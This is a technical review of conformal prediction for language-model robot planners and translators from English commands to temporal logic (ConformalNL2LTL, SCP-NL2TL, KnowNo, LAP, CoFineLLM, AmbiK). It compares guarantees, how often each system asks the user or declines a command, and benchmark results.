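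Suppose the system uses only GPT-4o, and in 2% of commands the model's ten answers omit the correct symbol at some step. About 91% of calibration sets of 200 commands would then contain at least two such cases and give q̂ = 1. Each prediction set would include every answer GPT-4o returned, so the system would ask the user whenever the ten answers differed. The success rate still could not exceed 98%, because in 2% of commands a set would lack the correct symbol. The user would halt the translation if that set had several members, but if it had only one, the system would add a wrong symbol without asking.

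*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes the same limit for repeated-sampling methods in general. They can achieve valid coverage only if the target is below the share of calibration cases whose samples include the correct answer.

ConformalNL2LTL states that the guarantee holds for any fixed number of queries, m. That is true as long as q̂ stays below 1, but m also affects how often a model fails to produce the correct answer. If a model gives the correct symbol with probability 0.3 per query, it misses it in all of ten queries 2.8% of the time, and in all of five queries 17% of the time. The joint score adds to the risk, because a miss by either model raises a command's score to 1.

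Builders can check for the problem before deployment by counting the calibration commands that needed someone to type in an answer. If there is at most one among 200, the 99% threshold stays below 1 and the proof holds. If there are more, they can increase m, lower the target or switch to a model that finds the correct symbol more often. Labelling more commands would not help if the true rate of missing answers is above 1%.

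KnowNo avoids the problem with its "not listed here" option. A translator could include a similar option, but it would need a confidence score. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) proposes estimating the "missing mass", the total probability of all answers not yet sampled. The classic Good–Turing estimate is the share of samples whose answer appeared exactly once. If ten samples all give the same answer, the estimate is 0, even if that answer is wrong.

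*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) tested a Good–Turing score with a catch-all label at a fixed number of samples. In 24 of 29 combinations of language model and dataset, the calibrated rule attached the label to every set. A translator that behaved this way would ask the user an open question at every symbol, which would be about as much work as writing the formula. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) instead keeps sampling until a calibrated stopping rule is met. A translator built this way could use more queries on hard symbols and fewer on easy ones, but more queries wouldn't help with a symbol that the model never produces.

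### Success rates and questions

The group wrote 1,000 delivery and transport commands, each paired with a formula, for a robot that can move, pick things up, put them down and take pictures. The set has 365 easy commands (at most two propositions), 440 medium ones (three or four) and 195 hard ones (five or more). In each round, the group drew 200 commands for calibration and 20 for testing, and checked the resulting formulas by hand. The table gives averages over ten rounds.

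| Target | Success, both models | Commands with a question, both models | Success, GPT-4o alone | Commands with a question, GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 95.33% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 97% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

At the 99% target, DeepSeek-V3 cut the share of commands that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%, and the share of symbols from 7.43% to 0.38%. The two models evidently tend to be unsure about different things, and the method relies on this difference.

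The success rates agree with the targets, but 200 test commands are too few to confirm this precisely. A measured rate of 94.44% is compatible with a true rate from about 90% to 97%, and 99.24% means one or two formulas were wrong.

The description of the test also does not quite fit the results. Averages over ten rounds of 20 commands must be multiples of half a percentage point, but none of the three success rates for both models is. The figures for GPT-4o alone are the same as in the 2025 version, which describes rounds of 50 test commands, yet the revised version describes them as coming from the same data as the figures for both models. These discrepancies could explain a difference of about one percentage point in the success rates, but not a ninefold difference in how often the user had to help.

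GPT-4o alone fell slightly short of the strictest target, scoring 98.2% against 99%. Over ten rounds of 50 commands, that is nine wrong formulas, where the target allows five. If the true rate were exactly 99%, nine or more errors would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The shortfall could also come from cases where no query returned the correct answer, and the result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

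At the 95% target, the system with both models never asked the user for help, so its 94.44% success rate came from the two language models and a threshold alone. A version without conformal prediction, which always adds GPT-4o's most frequent answer, translated 87.4% of 182 commands correctly. The seven-point gap suggests that DeepSeek-V3 corrects many of GPT-4o's errors. The contribution of calibration is less clear, because none of the baselines uses DeepSeek-V3. Pooling the twenty answers and adding the most frequent one might have closed part of the gap.

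The group also compared earlier translators on the 182 commands, without help from a user. Lang2LTL finds the phrases that refer to places and objects, turns each into a proposition, and has a language model translate the remaining structure. It reached 82.87% when its prompt included the group's solved examples and 53.53% when it included only Lang2LTL's own.

The other translator, nl2spec, reached 73.16%. Cosler (2023) describes it as an interactive tool that breaks a command into fragments, such as "do not hold at the same time", and shows a small formula for each, which the user can edit or delete. The ConformalNL2LTL group turned this editing off to compare all the baselines fairly, so the result is for nl2spec without its central feature.

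One baseline, CMAS, has a language model write the robot's plan directly from the English command, without a formula. It succeeded in 88% of cases, about the same as the 87.4% for translation without conformal prediction. Translating these commands into temporal logic therefore did not by itself make the robot more likely to succeed. HERACLEs did far better than planners that worked from English, but its user had written the formula.

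### Parentheses, and a command with two readings

Most of the wrong formulas had a parenthesis in the wrong place. For the command "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote

◇(monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ □monument_3

instead of

◇(monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ □monument_3)

The wrong formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step onwards. Unless the robot starts there, the planning software will find no plan, so this mistake would at least be noticed. The group also saw propositions that obeyed the naming rules but were meaningless.

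Sometimes a pair of parentheses separates two formulas that are both defensible. One of the hard commands begins "Avoid going to region 5 until you reach street 4 while delivering" and then describes the delivery, in which the robot takes pass 4 from house 4 to office 1. The dataset gives this formula as correct:

(¬region_5 U street_4) ∧ ◇(house_4 ∧ ◇(p_pass_4 ∧ ◇(office_1 ∧ pd)))

The outer parentheses on the left are there for clarity. The group acknowledges that "while" also allows another reading:

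¬region_5 U (street_4 ∧ ◇(house_4 ∧ ◇(p_pass_4 ∧ ◇(office_1 ∧ pd))))

In the dataset's formula, the ban on region 5 and the delivery are separate requirements, so the robot may make the delivery before, during or after its trip to street 4. The alternative requires it to reach street 4 first and then make the whole delivery. A robot that collects the pass at house 4, goes through street 4 to office 1 and never enters region 5 satisfies the dataset's formula but violates the alternative.

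The group counts the alternative as an error because a translation is correct only if it allows exactly the same plans as the command. The two possible mistakes differ in severity, though. Every plan that satisfies the alternative also satisfies the dataset's formula, so a robot given the alternative by mistake would still do what the group meant, perhaps by a longer route. If the user meant the alternative and the robot received the dataset's formula, it might deliver the pass before going to street 4.

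Some ambiguous sentences cause no such trouble. Cosler gives the example "a holds until b holds or always a holds", where "or" could apply to the whole sentence or only to what follows "until". The two readings give the formulas (a U b) ∨ □a and a U (b ∨ □a), which are true in exactly the same cases, so a translator can use either.

For the delivery command, the guarantee refers to the reading that the group chose when it wrote the dataset. If GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3's answers both split between the two formulas, the user decides. If all of GPT-4o's answers follow the alternative, the system writes the alternative without asking, and the test records a failure. A user who means the alternative may also get the dataset's formula, which the test would record as a success. The measured success rate therefore partly reflects agreement with the people who labelled the commands. It carries over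 to other users only if they mean the same things by the same words, and to new commands only if these resemble the old ones. On commands about unfamiliar activities, such as relaying messages, the success rate fell below every target.

The group suggests prefix notation as a remedy for misplaced parentheses, though it would require new prompts. Prefix notation puts each operator before the expressions it applies to, so formulas need no parentheses. The dataset's formula for the delivery command would then begin with ∧ and the alternative with U. A split between the two readings would show in the answers for the first symbol, before the system had written anything.

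## SCP-NL2TL: accepting a formula or declining to translate

ConformalNL2LTL resolves uncertainty while it is generating the formula. Wang and colleagues' SCP-NL2TL acts after a translator has finished, either passing the formula to the planning software or withholding it. SCP-NL2TL can be added to any translator, including a commercial model that doesn't provide probabilities.

Wang and colleagues object that a planner cannot execute a set of candidates. They also point out that coverage limits only how often a set lacks the correct formula. The error rate among the outputs a robot acts on can be much higher.

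### Errors among unaided actions

At 95% coverage, for example, a robot that asks for help with 800 of 1,000 commands may still act wrongly on 50 of the other 200, or a quarter of the commands it carries out without help.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive this rate for questions with two possible answers:

error rate among singletons = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of singletons

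A set with both answers always contains the correct one and an empty set never does, so all other misses are singletons. In the example, the formula gives 0.05/0.20, or 25%. With more than two options, a set with several answers can also lack the correct one, so the formula gives an upper limit. A robot's operators can estimate this limit by counting empty sets and singletons, without knowing any correct answers.

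When Liang and colleagues reran KnowNo, more than a third of the singleton sets were wrong. But at most 22.5% of all sets were singletons, so the robot acted wrongly without asking on at most 8% of all commands, well below the 15% its target allowed.

That 8% is a joint risk, the probability over all inputs that an output is both accepted and wrong. SCP-NL2TL guarantees a limit on this risk for translators that produce one formula instead of a set.

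### Two scores for a finished formula

SCP-NL2TL gives each formula a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for formulas that look less reliable. Half of the score comes from back-translation. GPT-5.2 turns the formula back into English without seeing the command. GPT-5.4 then rates how well the English matches the command, from 0 to 100, on logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The back-translation score is 1 minus one-hundredth of the average rating. A formula that breaks the grammar of the logic gets the worst score, 1.

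One example uses signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits to the operators of LTL. The formula □₃₋₁₂ q means that q holds at every moment from 3 to 12 time units from now. The correct translation was □(p → □₃₋₁₂ q), which requires q to hold from 3 to 12 time units after any moment when p holds. GPT-5.2 wrote □₃₋₁₂(p → q), which requires q whenever p holds, but only from 3 to 12 time units into the mission. This formula is valid and reads well, but GPT-5.4 rated its back-translation at only 40 for time limits and 68 on average. The formula's score was 0.32, and the system withheld it.

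The other half of the score measures how much repeated translations agree. The translator receives the same command five times, and software uses fixed rules to group logically equivalent formulas, so p ∧ q and q ∧ p count as the same formula. If four of the five agree, the score for this half is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

Repeated translation catches errors that the translator makes only sometimes, while back-translation can also catch those it makes every time. In the STL test, 78% of translations were wrong when the five versions disagreed, but 37.5% were wrong even when they agreed. Among the cases where all five agreed, back-translation scored a wrong formula worse than a right one in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That signal is weak, but it is the only one available in these cases.

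Combining the two scores worked better than using either alone. The table shows the share of pairs in which the wrong formula got the worse score. SpaTiaL is a logic for describing where objects are relative to each other over time.

| Logic | Repeated translation | Back-translation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 66% | 63% | 71% |
| LTL | 61% | 69% | 71% |
| SpaTiaL | 87% | 87% | 92% |

Both scores can miss the same error. If a command is ambiguous, the translator may produce the same unintended reading all five times, and the back-translation will match the command too. Wang and colleagues found 114 command texts in their benchmark that appear with conflicting correct formulas. No score based only on the command and the formula can classify all of these correctly.

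### The acceptance rule

The system accepts a formula if its score is at or below a threshold. Wang and colleagues set this threshold using conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. The method limits the average of any loss that has a maximum and never increases as the system becomes more cautious. If the loss is 1 when a prediction set lacks the correct option and 0 otherwise, the method gives the same threshold as ordinary conformal prediction. In SCP-NL2TL, the loss is 1 when the system accepts a wrong formula and 0 when it accepts a correct one or declines.

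The builders collect n commands with known correct formulas, run the translator on them and score the results. They then take the highest threshold for which

(accepted wrong formulas + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the risk budget, the largest joint risk the user will tolerate. With 199 calibration commands and a 5% budget, at most 9 wrong formulas may pass the threshold, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. The added 1 allows for the new command, whose formula may also be wrong.

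The proof uses a ranking, as it does for coverage. The wrong formulas for the 199 calibration commands and the new command are ranked together by score. The threshold accepts at most nine wrong calibration formulas, so if the system accepts a wrong formula for the new command, that formula must be among the ten lowest-scoring wrong formulas. Each of the 200 commands is equally likely to be the new one, so this happens with probability at most 10/200, or 5%.

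Like coverage, this 5% is an average over many calibration sets. With a single set of 199 independent commands, there is up to a 10% chance that the true joint risk is above 7%.

### When the system has to decline everything

Formulas with the same score are accepted or declined together. Suppose 10 wrong formulas among the 199 share the lowest score of all. Any threshold that accepts one of them accepts all 10, which gives (10 + 1)/200 = 5.5% and exceeds the budget. The only threshold that satisfies the rule then accepts nothing, so the system declines every command. Builders can check for this before deployment.

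Repeated translation often produces ties, because five versions allow only five different scores. In the STL test, with 600 calibration commands, the smallest feasible budget was 27% when the repeated-translation score was used alone. This implies that 161 wrong formulas shared the lowest score. It was 5.8% with back-translation and 4.8% with the combined score.

Wang and colleagues recommend a larger calibration set or a larger budget when the rule accepts nothing. More calibration commands help only if the added 1 in the calculation causes the problem. If 5.5% of all commands produce wrong formulas with the best possible score, a larger calibration set will contain them in about the same proportion, and the rule will still accept nothing at a 5% budget.

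### Joint risk and trust in an accepted formula

Joint risk is the share of all formulas that are both accepted and wrong, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher. If the system accepts 500 of 1,000 formulas and 50 of those 500 are wrong, the joint risk is 5% but the error rate among accepted formulas is 10%. SCP-NL2TL addresses the objection that a planner needs a single formula, but it doesn't limit this error rate. KnowNo's coverage guarantee already keeps joint risk within ε.

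Limiting the error rate among accepted formulas is harder because a higher threshold raises both the number of errors and the number of accepted formulas, so their ratio can go up or down. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can fail by almost any amount if the loss can either rise or fall as the threshold increases. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to the ratio's denominator, the number of accepted cases, being random. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) targets the risk among accepted cases but returns prediction sets, which a planner cannot execute.

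Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, offer guarantees for both joint risk and the error rate among accepted outputs. For the latter, their method processes a batch of new cases together and limits the average error per accepted case. They recommend joint risk when total harm must stay under a fixed limit, and the error rate per accepted case when the system should accept only low-risk cases. An operator who can tolerate 50 failed missions in 1,000 could use joint risk, but someone about to run one accepted formula near other people needs to know how likely that formula is to be wrong.

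*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* prefers the error rate among accepted answers for a similar reason, since the user can see whether the system has answered. Its lower bound on correctness is the share of correct answers that the system keeps, multiplied by the model's accuracy and divided by the share of questions the system answers. The derivation treats accuracy on the calibration set as the true accuracy, but the two are equal only on average, so the bound is closer to an estimate than a guarantee.

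### A screen for unfamiliar commands

The joint-risk guarantee requires new commands to be exchangeable with the calibration commands, so SCP-NL2TL screens each command before translating it. A separate model converts the command into a vector, and SCP-NL2TL measures that vector's average distance from the vectors of the most similar commands in a reference collection. If the distance is large, it treats the command as unusual.

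The screen has its own calibration set, of 50 commands in the experiments. At the 5% level, the screen rejects a new command if at most one of the 50 is at least as far from the reference collection as the new one. By the rank argument, it rejects an ordinary command at most 5% of the time.

SCP-NL2TL uses the threshold to decline when a formula looks wrong, and the screen to decline when a command is so unusual that the guarantee may not apply. The screen compares only commands, so it can't detect a familiar-looking command that the translator often mistranslates.

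### Results in three logics

Wang and colleagues divided the data for each logic into three tiers. For STL and LTL, a command is small if its correct formula has at most two atomic propositions, medium if it has three and large if it has four or more. For SpaTiaL, the tiers depend on how deeply the formula is nested and how much it branches. GPT-5.2 translated the STL and LTL commands with twenty solved examples in its prompt, and a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned for the task translated the SpaTiaL commands. Each test used 200 calibration commands and 150 test commands from one tier, and the results are averages over 100 random splits.

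The comparison method uses the same combined score but sets the threshold with the ordinary coverage rule. The table gives results for a 10% risk budget.

| Logic | Tier | Wrong translations | Joint risk, SCP-NL2TL | Joint risk, coverage threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | Small | 42.3% | 6.9% | 32.6% |
| STL | Medium | 43.4% | 9.7% | 32.9% |
| STL | Large | 55.1% | 9.4% | 37.3% |
| LTL | Small | 64.9% | Declined everything | 56.5% |
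| LTL | Medium | 50.3% | 7.7% | 32.9% |
| LTL | Large | 50.3% | 9.8% | 27.2% |
| SpaTiaL | Small | 3.7% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| SpaTiaL | Medium | 14.9% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| SpaTiaL | Large | 30.9% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

Wang and colleagues tested six budgets from 5% to 30% on every tier. SCP-NL2TL never exceeded a budget by more than one standard error. The coverage threshold did so in 13 of 18 combinations of tier and budget for STL, 13 of 18 for LTL and 2 of 18 for SpaTiaL. The coverage threshold accepts more formulas, both right and wrong, when the target is stricter. With a 5% budget on small LTL commands, it would have passed about 91 wrong formulas to the planner for every 150 commands.

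The comparison shows only that a coverage threshold is the wrong rule for deciding whether to accept a single formula. These failures are not evidence against KnowNo or ConformalNL2LTL, because neither uses a coverage threshold that way.

The method worked best on large SpaTiaL commands. It declined about 23 of every 100, which reduced wrong formulas reaching the planner from 31 to 9, so nearly every formula it declined was wrong. Among the 77 it accepted, about 11% were wrong. When Wang and colleagues merged the three SpaTiaL tiers, the method accepted 88.9% of commands at a 10% budget.

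On STL, with the tiers merged, SCP-NL2TL accepted only 34.7% of formulas. It could have accepted about 62% with a score that ranked every correct formula above every wrong one, and 21% with a score no better than chance. If it used its whole error budget, about 29% of the accepted formulas were wrong, and it declined more than half of the correct ones. Without selection, 48% of the translations were wrong, so accepted formulas were more reliable than average but still a poor basis for an unsupervised mission.

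On LTL, the system declined every command at a 10% budget when small, medium and large commands were calibrated together. Calibrating each size separately made that budget feasible for medium and large commands, but small ones needed a budget of at least 18.4%. Almost all errors on small commands involved a wrong operator or nesting. These mistakes are hard to detect in a six-word command because both the correct and incorrect formulas read plausibly.

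Separate calibration requires assigning each new command to a tier. The STL and LTL tiers depend on the correct formula, which a deployed system doesn't have, so builders would need another way to sort commands. The STL and LTL examples also contain placeholders such as "prop_1" instead of names or descriptions of objects. They therefore test whether the translator gets the logic and timing right, but not whether it can identify which bowl a person means.

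A better translator may help more than a better acceptance rule. Wang and colleagues also ran an older, smaller model fine-tuned for temporal logic translation, and about 2% of its formulas were wrong. At that rate, the system could accept every formula and stay within a 5% error limit.

### Calibrating on one tier and deploying on another

Wang and colleagues tested the screen under shifts for STL only. They calibrated on one tier and used the same threshold and screen on another, again with a 10% budget.

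| Calibrated on | Tested on | Joint risk, no screen | Joint risk, with screen | Commands the screen rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Medium | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Small | Large | 8.3% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| Medium | Small | 10.9% | 2.6% | 39.5% |
| Medium | Large | 12.3% | 7.6% | 25.3% |
| Large | Small | 10.9% | 2.6% | 32.1% |
| Large | Medium | 15.1% | 15.1% | 2.6% |

The screen brought risk back under budget in three of the four settings that had exceeded it. It made no difference in the setting with the highest risk, where the builders calibrated on large commands and tested on medium ones. Medium commands look ordinary next to large ones, so the screen rejected few, and the threshold would have declined those anyway. In the four settings that did not test medium commands, between 39% and 72% of the commands that only the screen rejected had wrong translations. The system could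 have handled the rest.

In the shift experiment, joint risk exceeded the 10% budget even when calibration and test commands came from the same tier, reaching 12.5% for medium commands and 13.7% for large ones. This is hard to explain because the main test gave 9.7% and 9.4% for the same tiers and budget. The paper's text also gives a range of 10.9% to 15.1% for joint risk under all six shifts, but its table includes values of 6.4% and 8.3%. The shift results therefore deserve less weight than the main results until someone repeats the experiment.

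### Declining compared with asking

When SCP-NL2TL declines a command, the user gets no formula and no question. They can reword the command, write the formula themselves or give up. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* weighs accepted outputs against declined ones by adding a value for each accepted output and subtracting a penalty for each declined one. At the STL acceptance rate of 34.7%, the total is positive only if the value of an accepted formula is at least 1.9 times the penalty for declining. At the SpaTiaL rate of 88.9%, the value only has to be about an eighth of the penalty.

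Rewording also weakens the guarantee. Declined commands are harder than average, and a user who keeps rewording one until the system accepts it gives the system several chances to accept a wrong formula. The error rate per mission can therefore exceed 5% even when the limit for each attempt is 5%.

ConformalNL2LTL asks the user about one symbol so that it can continue translating, but the user must be able to read temporal logic. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead asks questions in plain language before translating. It first looks for missing details. If the command is that a signal "will decrease", for example, it asks by how much. It then looks for phrases with several meanings, such as "the next 30 seconds" when the starting point is unclear. To write a question about such a phrase, a language model produces several candidate formulas, translates them back into English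 and compares the results with the command. ClarifySTL uses this back-translation to decide what to ask, whereas SCP-NL2TL uses it to decide whether to accept a formula.

In a human evaluation, ClarifySTL clarified 93.8% of defective requirements, but it offers no guaranteed error rate. Its own worked example also shows how a translation can go wrong after a good question. The user explains that signal x₂ should decrease by 0.5 over the 30 seconds after x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The system then writes

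◇₁₀₋₁₅₀(x₁ > 0.2) → □₀₋₃₀(x₂ < 0.5)

This formula requires x₂ to stay below 0.5, not to fall by 0.5, and it counts the 30 seconds from the start of the mission. The user answered both questions clearly, but the formula gets both answers wrong. Builders could add an acceptance test like SCP-NL2TL's after the questions, provided they calibrate it on commands that have already gone through clarification.

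## Asking fewer questions, and asking about the right commands

A robot that asks about everything can meet any coverage target. In *CoFineLLM*, Kantaros's group tested Gemma3-1B, a small language model from Google, on a simulated robot with six possible actions at each step. Before fine-tuning, with a 95% target, every prediction set contained all six actions, so the robot asked for help at every step. It completed 100% of its missions.

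Gemma3-1B put high confidence in wrong actions, leaving very little for the correct ones. With 400 calibration missions and a 95% target, the threshold is the 381st smallest score. If 20 missions contain a step where the correct action gets almost no confidence, the threshold can become so loose that every set includes every action. The guarantee still holds, but the person then has to choose every action.

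The choice of scoring rule also affects the size of the prediction sets. Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, compared several scores for image classifiers. With 100 categories and a 99% coverage target, the best score produced sets averaging 10.6 labels and the worst produced sets averaging 19.2, at about the same coverage. Builders who want fewer questions can therefore improve either the score or the model.

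### Checking whether an action is possible

Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, improve the score. Their planner, LAP, keeps KnowNo's list of options and letter confidences, but multiplies each confidence by a feasibility score between 0 and 1. It can compute this score in three ways, alone or combined:

- An object check gives 1 if every object named in the option is on the robot's list of detected objects, and 0 otherwise.
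- A safety prompt asks the language model whether the action is "possible and safe" in the scene, and uses the probability of the answer "True".
- A camera check uses a vision model's confidence that the named objects are in the image.

In the bowl example, the model gave 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.42 to the metal one. If the safety prompt gives them feasibility scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the products are 0.46 and 0.02. Only the plastic bowl passes a cut-off of 0.40, so the robot acts without asking. The object check removes options that mention objects the model has wrongly treated as present, such as a coffee cup that the person named but that is not on the counter.

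Mullen and Manocha tested LAP with GPT-4 on KnowNo's tasks. In the tabletop simulation, the object check reduced the share of scenarios in which the robot asked a question from 30.1% to 8.9% at a 60% success rate. In a real kitchen, the object check and safety prompt together reduced that share from 63% to 42% at a 70% success rate. The kitchen robot had no arm, so it drove to the chosen object and a person put the object in its basket. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, LAP also did better than KnowNo.

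These comparisons show that LAP's score is better, but they do not test a guarantee. Mullen and Manocha tried a range of cut-offs and compared the two methods where their success rates matched, instead of calibrating to a target. Their headline success rates are also well below KnowNo's usual target of 85%. The gain was smaller over the whole range of cut-offs, with the area under the curve of success against help (higher is better) rising from 0.699 to 0.780 in simulation and from 0.67 to 0.72 in the kitchen. LAP's rule is to ask whenever the set does not contain exactly one option, but the measured help rate counts only sets with two or more. Multiplying by feasibility can only lower a score, which makes empty sets more likely, so a robot that followed the rule might ask more often than the measured rate.

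Builders can still calibrate LAP in the usual way, because coverage holds for any score they fix beforehand, but they need to compute the threshold from the products rather than the original confidences. With the object check, if the robot fails to detect the mug a person wants, every option that names the mug scores 0. If this happens in more than a share ε of calibration scenarios, the required confidence falls to 0 and every option enters every set. In four of the 20 scenarios where a vision model listed the objects, it included objects that weren't there. The object check could not catch these because it relies on the same list, but the camera check helped to screen them out.

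### Training a model to produce smaller sets

Mullen and Manocha fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the tabletop task and found that help rates rose by 14% on average. The fine-tuned model did worse on kinds of ambiguity left out of its training data. The objective in ordinary fine-tuning depends only on the model's confidence in the correct answer, not on how many other options pass the threshold.

Stutz and colleagues developed conformal training to reduce set size directly. A neural network learns by small adjustments to its weights, so the quantity it minimises has to respond smoothly to them. Two steps of conformal prediction do not respond smoothly, because an option is either in the set or out of it and the threshold comes from sorting scores.

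To smooth the first step, Stutz and colleagues give each option a partial membership of

σ((p − c)/T), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here p is the option's confidence, c is the confidence required to enter the set, and T controls how gradually membership changes with confidence. With c = 0.40 and T = 0.1, the plastic bowl at 0.48 counts as 0.69 of a member and the metal bowl at 0.42 as 0.55. The penalty is the amount by which total membership exceeds 1, which is 0.24 for these two options. For the second step, the method replaces sorting with a smooth approximation, so the threshold also responds gradually to the weights. It splits each small batch of training examples in half, then computes the threshold on one half and the penalty on the other.

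Kantaros's group adapted this idea to robot planning in a simpler form. *CoFineLLM* smooths only set membership and leaves the threshold step as it is. It recomputes the threshold every ten training epochs on 400 separate missions and holds it constant in between. The training loss has two parts. The first is the standard penalty for low confidence in the correct action. The second is

λ × max(0, p_rival − c)

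where p_rival is the highest confidence of any wrong action and λ is a weight. This part applies only if the correct action is already in the set. For example, with c = 0.40, a correct action at 0.48 and a rival at 0.42, the penalty is 0.02λ. If the correct action had only 0.35, the second part would be zero, and training would first raise the confidence in the correct action.

*CoFineLLM* describes a smooth switch for turning on the second part but lists a hard one in its settings. Training can still work with a hard switch because the rival's confidence changes smoothly with the weights.

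The group fine-tuned Gemma3-1B with a 95% target and λ = 0.1 on 4,000 missions, such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key", in a small grid world. They tested it on 400 new missions at several targets. The table compares it with a model they fine-tuned using only the first part of the loss.

| Target | Average set size, ordinary | Average set size, CoFineLLM | Steps with a question, ordinary | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Missions without a question, ordinary | Missions without a question, CoFineLLM |
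|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.037 | 1.010 | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 1.077 | 1.046 | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 1.138 | 1.109 | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 1.159 | 1.154 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which reduced the share of steps with a question from 100% to 12.7% at the 95% target. Adding the second part of the loss reduced it further to 9.7%, but this added benefit nearly disappeared at the 96% target. A larger weight, λ = 0.5, helped less, with a question in 11.5% of steps.

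Missions succeeded more often than the targets required. At the 85% target, CoFineLLM completed 97% of missions. This may be because the grid allows several correct routes, while coverage counts only the one the group recorded as correct.

The group also tried a loss based on conformal training, but the model still had six actions per set and asked a question at every step. They explain that Gemma3-1B's confidences started so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in the weights barely affected the loss. However, they used their own training procedure, without the smooth threshold, so the result does not show that the complete method of Stutz and colleagues would fail.

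After training, all these methods need a calibration set that was not used in training. If builders calibrated on the training missions, the model might give every correct action a confidence of 0.99 because it was trained on the answers. The required confidence would then be 0.99, and many correct actions on new missions would fall below it. Stutz and colleagues therefore discard the thresholds they compute during training and calibrate again on held-out data.

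The 400 missions that CoFineLLM uses to set its threshold during training are not entirely new data either, since the threshold affects the weights. *CoFineLLM* says the final calibration set may be different, but does not say whether the reported results used new missions. Reuse would probably have little effect, because the missions influence training only through one number every ten epochs, but the proof requires new missions.

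### What a better model cannot know

In the grid-world experiment, the planner asked for help because of the model's limitations. The missions were clear and the prompts described where the objects were, so a competent planner would have needed no help. Some other commands are ambiguous, and even a perfect planner has to ask about them. If a person says "bring me the mug" and there are two mugs, only that person knows which one they meant.

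Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as a model's lack of knowledge, and counts ambiguous phrasing as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. Larger models tend to have less epistemic uncertainty, but neither size nor more training can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains.

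A prediction set looks the same whether the model lacks knowledge or the command is ambiguous. If a person asks for "the bowl that is safe in the microwave" and the set contains both bowls, the model doesn't know which one is safe, and LAP's safety prompt or a better model could resolve this. If the person asks for "the mug" and the set contains two mugs, both options are feasible and only a question helps.

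Methods that reduce questions can therefore remove questions the robot should ask. When the correct action is in the prediction set, CoFineLLM penalises any other action that scores above the cut-off. If its training data included ambiguous commands, the penalty would lower the score of a mug that the person might just as well have wanted. Calibration afterwards would preserve coverage, but the model would have learned to assign high confidence to one choice when the command fits several. The group's missions are unambiguous, so they do not test for this effect.

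For question answering, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that standard uncertainty measures do not separate the two kinds, even when combined. Adding a separate prediction of whether a question is ambiguous helped detect model errors on both ambiguous and clear questions.

A second model can reveal gaps in the first one's knowledge. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, among answers rated most certain by an aleatoric score, models disagreed more about the wrong answers than about the right ones. This fits the large drop in questions when ConformalNL2LTL added DeepSeek-V3. Liang and colleagues' introspective planning instead has the model reason about what the person may mean before choosing.

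### A test with pairs of commands

Coverage and the overall help rate do not show whether a robot asks about the right commands. Suppose a robot receives 200 commands. Half are clear, and half leave open which of two equally likely mugs the person wants. One robot asks about all 100 mug commands and makes no mistakes. Another asks about 50 clear commands and 50 mug commands, guesses on the other 50 mug commands, and gets 25 wrong. Both ask 100 questions and meet an 85% target, since the second succeeds on 87.5% of commands.

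The AmbiK dataset can distinguish these robots because every ambiguous command has a clear counterpart in the same kitchen. In one pair, the clear command is to make coffee and pour it into a ceramic mug, and the ambiguous one says only "a mug" while a glass mug is also available. Language models wrote the commands, and three people from the team checked them, with more than 95% agreement. Ivanova and colleagues sort the ambiguous commands by what a robot needs to know to resolve them:

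- Preference commands (42%) depend on what the person wants, so the robot should ask.
- Common-sense commands (42.5%) have an answer most people would know. "Crack two eggs into the blender" normally means chicken eggs, even if there are goose eggs in the kitchen.
- Safety commands (15.5%) depend on general safety rules, such as which plates can go in the microwave.

The robot should normally resolve the last two kinds itself, though Ivanova and colleagues consider an obvious question less annoying if it concerns safety.

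They calibrated each method on 100 commands, half of them clear, with an 80% target, and tested it on 800. Besides KnowNo and LAP, they included LofreeCP, the frequency-based method from *API Is Enough*, and Binary, a baseline from the KnowNo paper. The table gives the share of commands that led to a question.

| Method | Language model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
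| Ideal in AmbiK | – | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo | Llama-2-7B | 58% | 56% | 54% | 56% |
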